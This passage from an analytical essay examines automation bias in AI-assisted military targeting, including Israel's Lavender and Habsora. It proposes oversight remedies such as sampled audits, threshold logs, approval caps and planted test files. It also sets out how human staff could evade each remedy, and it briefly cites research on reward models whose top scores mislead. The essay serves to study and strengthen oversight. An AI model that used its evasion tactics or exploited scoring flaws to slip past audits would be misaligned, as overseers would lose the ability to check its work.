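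236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 of conditions = about 524

If the sample did include all those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from people who already agreed with the advice, so they had no reason to change their answer.

The experiment has other limits. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. They also knew more about AI and scored higher during practice, 77% against 52%. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook something because the software failed to flag it.

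### From the laboratory to a staff under orders

Nobody pressured the cadets to approve more aircraft. Kahn and colleagues accept that orders could cause the same errors as bias, for example if a military's procedures required staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified. They attribute such errors to the organisation rather than the operator, and suggest that experiments on teams could test for them.

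*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger among paid online participants, who have no stake in the outcome and try to get through many tasks as fast as they can. The studies of online participants may still be the better guide to a targeting officer whose superiors judge him by the number of files he clears, because he is an expert with the same reason to hurry. For professionals without that pressure, the pattern would suggest that laboratory studies exaggerate the bias.

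Accurate software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people followed bad advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the testimony that Israeli officers stopped examining the evidence on individuals after a sample showed that Lavender's precision was 90%.

The reward-model experiments carry over less directly because more pressure there means keeping only the very highest score from a larger pool of candidates, whereas a commander who wants more targets accepts lower scores. The danger is then mainly the lower precision of names near the threshold, as in the Lavender arithmetic, and less the freak error at the top of the list. The laboratory pattern is more likely where a staff strikes only the first few entries on a ranked list, or rewrites files until they pass a fixed check. The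 experiments also don't include an enemy. Militants who learn which habits raise a score can change those habits, which may leave more civilians among the highest scores.

### Remedies and how a staff could game them

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the simplest remedy is for commanders to stop rewarding the count. They would still need a count of ready targets to plan flights and munitions, so other measures would have to offset its effect. There seems to be no published trial of the following remedies on a military staff.

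One option is to measure performance by the effects of strikes. Before a strike, analysts would write down the effect they expect and the date by which it should be visible, and a separate office would check whether it occurred. Analysts could game this by predicting something vague or something that would happen anyway, such as less traffic on a road the enemy is already abandoning.

A fairer test would compare targets just above and just below the cut line on the priority list. The two groups should be nearly equal in value, but aircraft strike only those above the line. If enemy activity around both groups changes by the same amount, the strikes probably achieved little. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of a rounding cut-off in the same way. An officer who knew about the comparison could push a favourite target over the line, so the staff would have to fix the ranking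 before learning how many sorties were available. Effects can also take months to appear, and by then the officer who made the prediction may have moved on, as officers did in Vietnam.

Sampled audits give a quicker answer. Whenever somebody lowers a threshold, outsiders would check a random sample of the names this added against evidence the software did not use. Checking 100 names at half an hour each would take 50 hours. If 60 prove correct, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is narrow enough to distinguish 60% from 90%. Gui and colleagues offer the closest evidence that such audits can work. They used half of their data to find where a reward model's top scores were misleading and to limit the size of the search, then tested that limit on the other half. In the six faulty combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points.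 A conventional test of how well the model ranked answers overall predicted the trouble almost as well, so a simpler audit might be enough.

A staff could evade an audit by lowering the threshold in steps too small to trigger one, or by lowering it just after the auditors leave. An automatic log of the threshold would expose both methods. If the staff widened the definition of a militant, neither the log nor an audit would reveal it unless the auditors used a definition that the staff could not change. An audit done when the software produces 200 names a day is also weak evidence of its precision at 1,000 a day.

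Fixed review times are easy to order, but they are also easy to evade. An officer can leave a file open for 30 minutes while he works on another, or call a target urgent if the rule exempts fleeting ones, as it probably must. Crifasi wants army doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene, but someone who clicks "accept" after 20 seconds has technically intervened. A cap on approvals would be harder to evade. If it allowed half an hour for each nomination, a reviewer could approve at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. Commanders who wanted more approvals would have a reason to appoint more reviewers, including badly trained ones.

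Supervisors could measure attention more directly by planting files they know to be wrong and recording how many the reviewers approve. They would need a reliable way to withdraw those files before anyone acted on them. Reviewers who learned to recognise the planted files could pass the test without reading the others properly.

The last remedy is to report how many nominations analysts and commanders reject, which Israel has not done for Habsora. A very low rejection rate would suggest that review is a formality, but staff can easily inflate the rate. If the software makes 1,000 nominations and analysts reject 100, the rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold to add 1,000 hopeless nominations, all of which analysts reject, would raise the rate to 55% while the same 900 go forward. Reporting rejections separately for each range of scores would reveal this. Staff could also resubmit a rejected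 name until an officer approved it, so rejections should be counted for each person or building instead of each file. Armed forces may object that such figures would help an enemy work out how the software operates. That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but an inspector or parliamentary committee with security clearance could still receive them.
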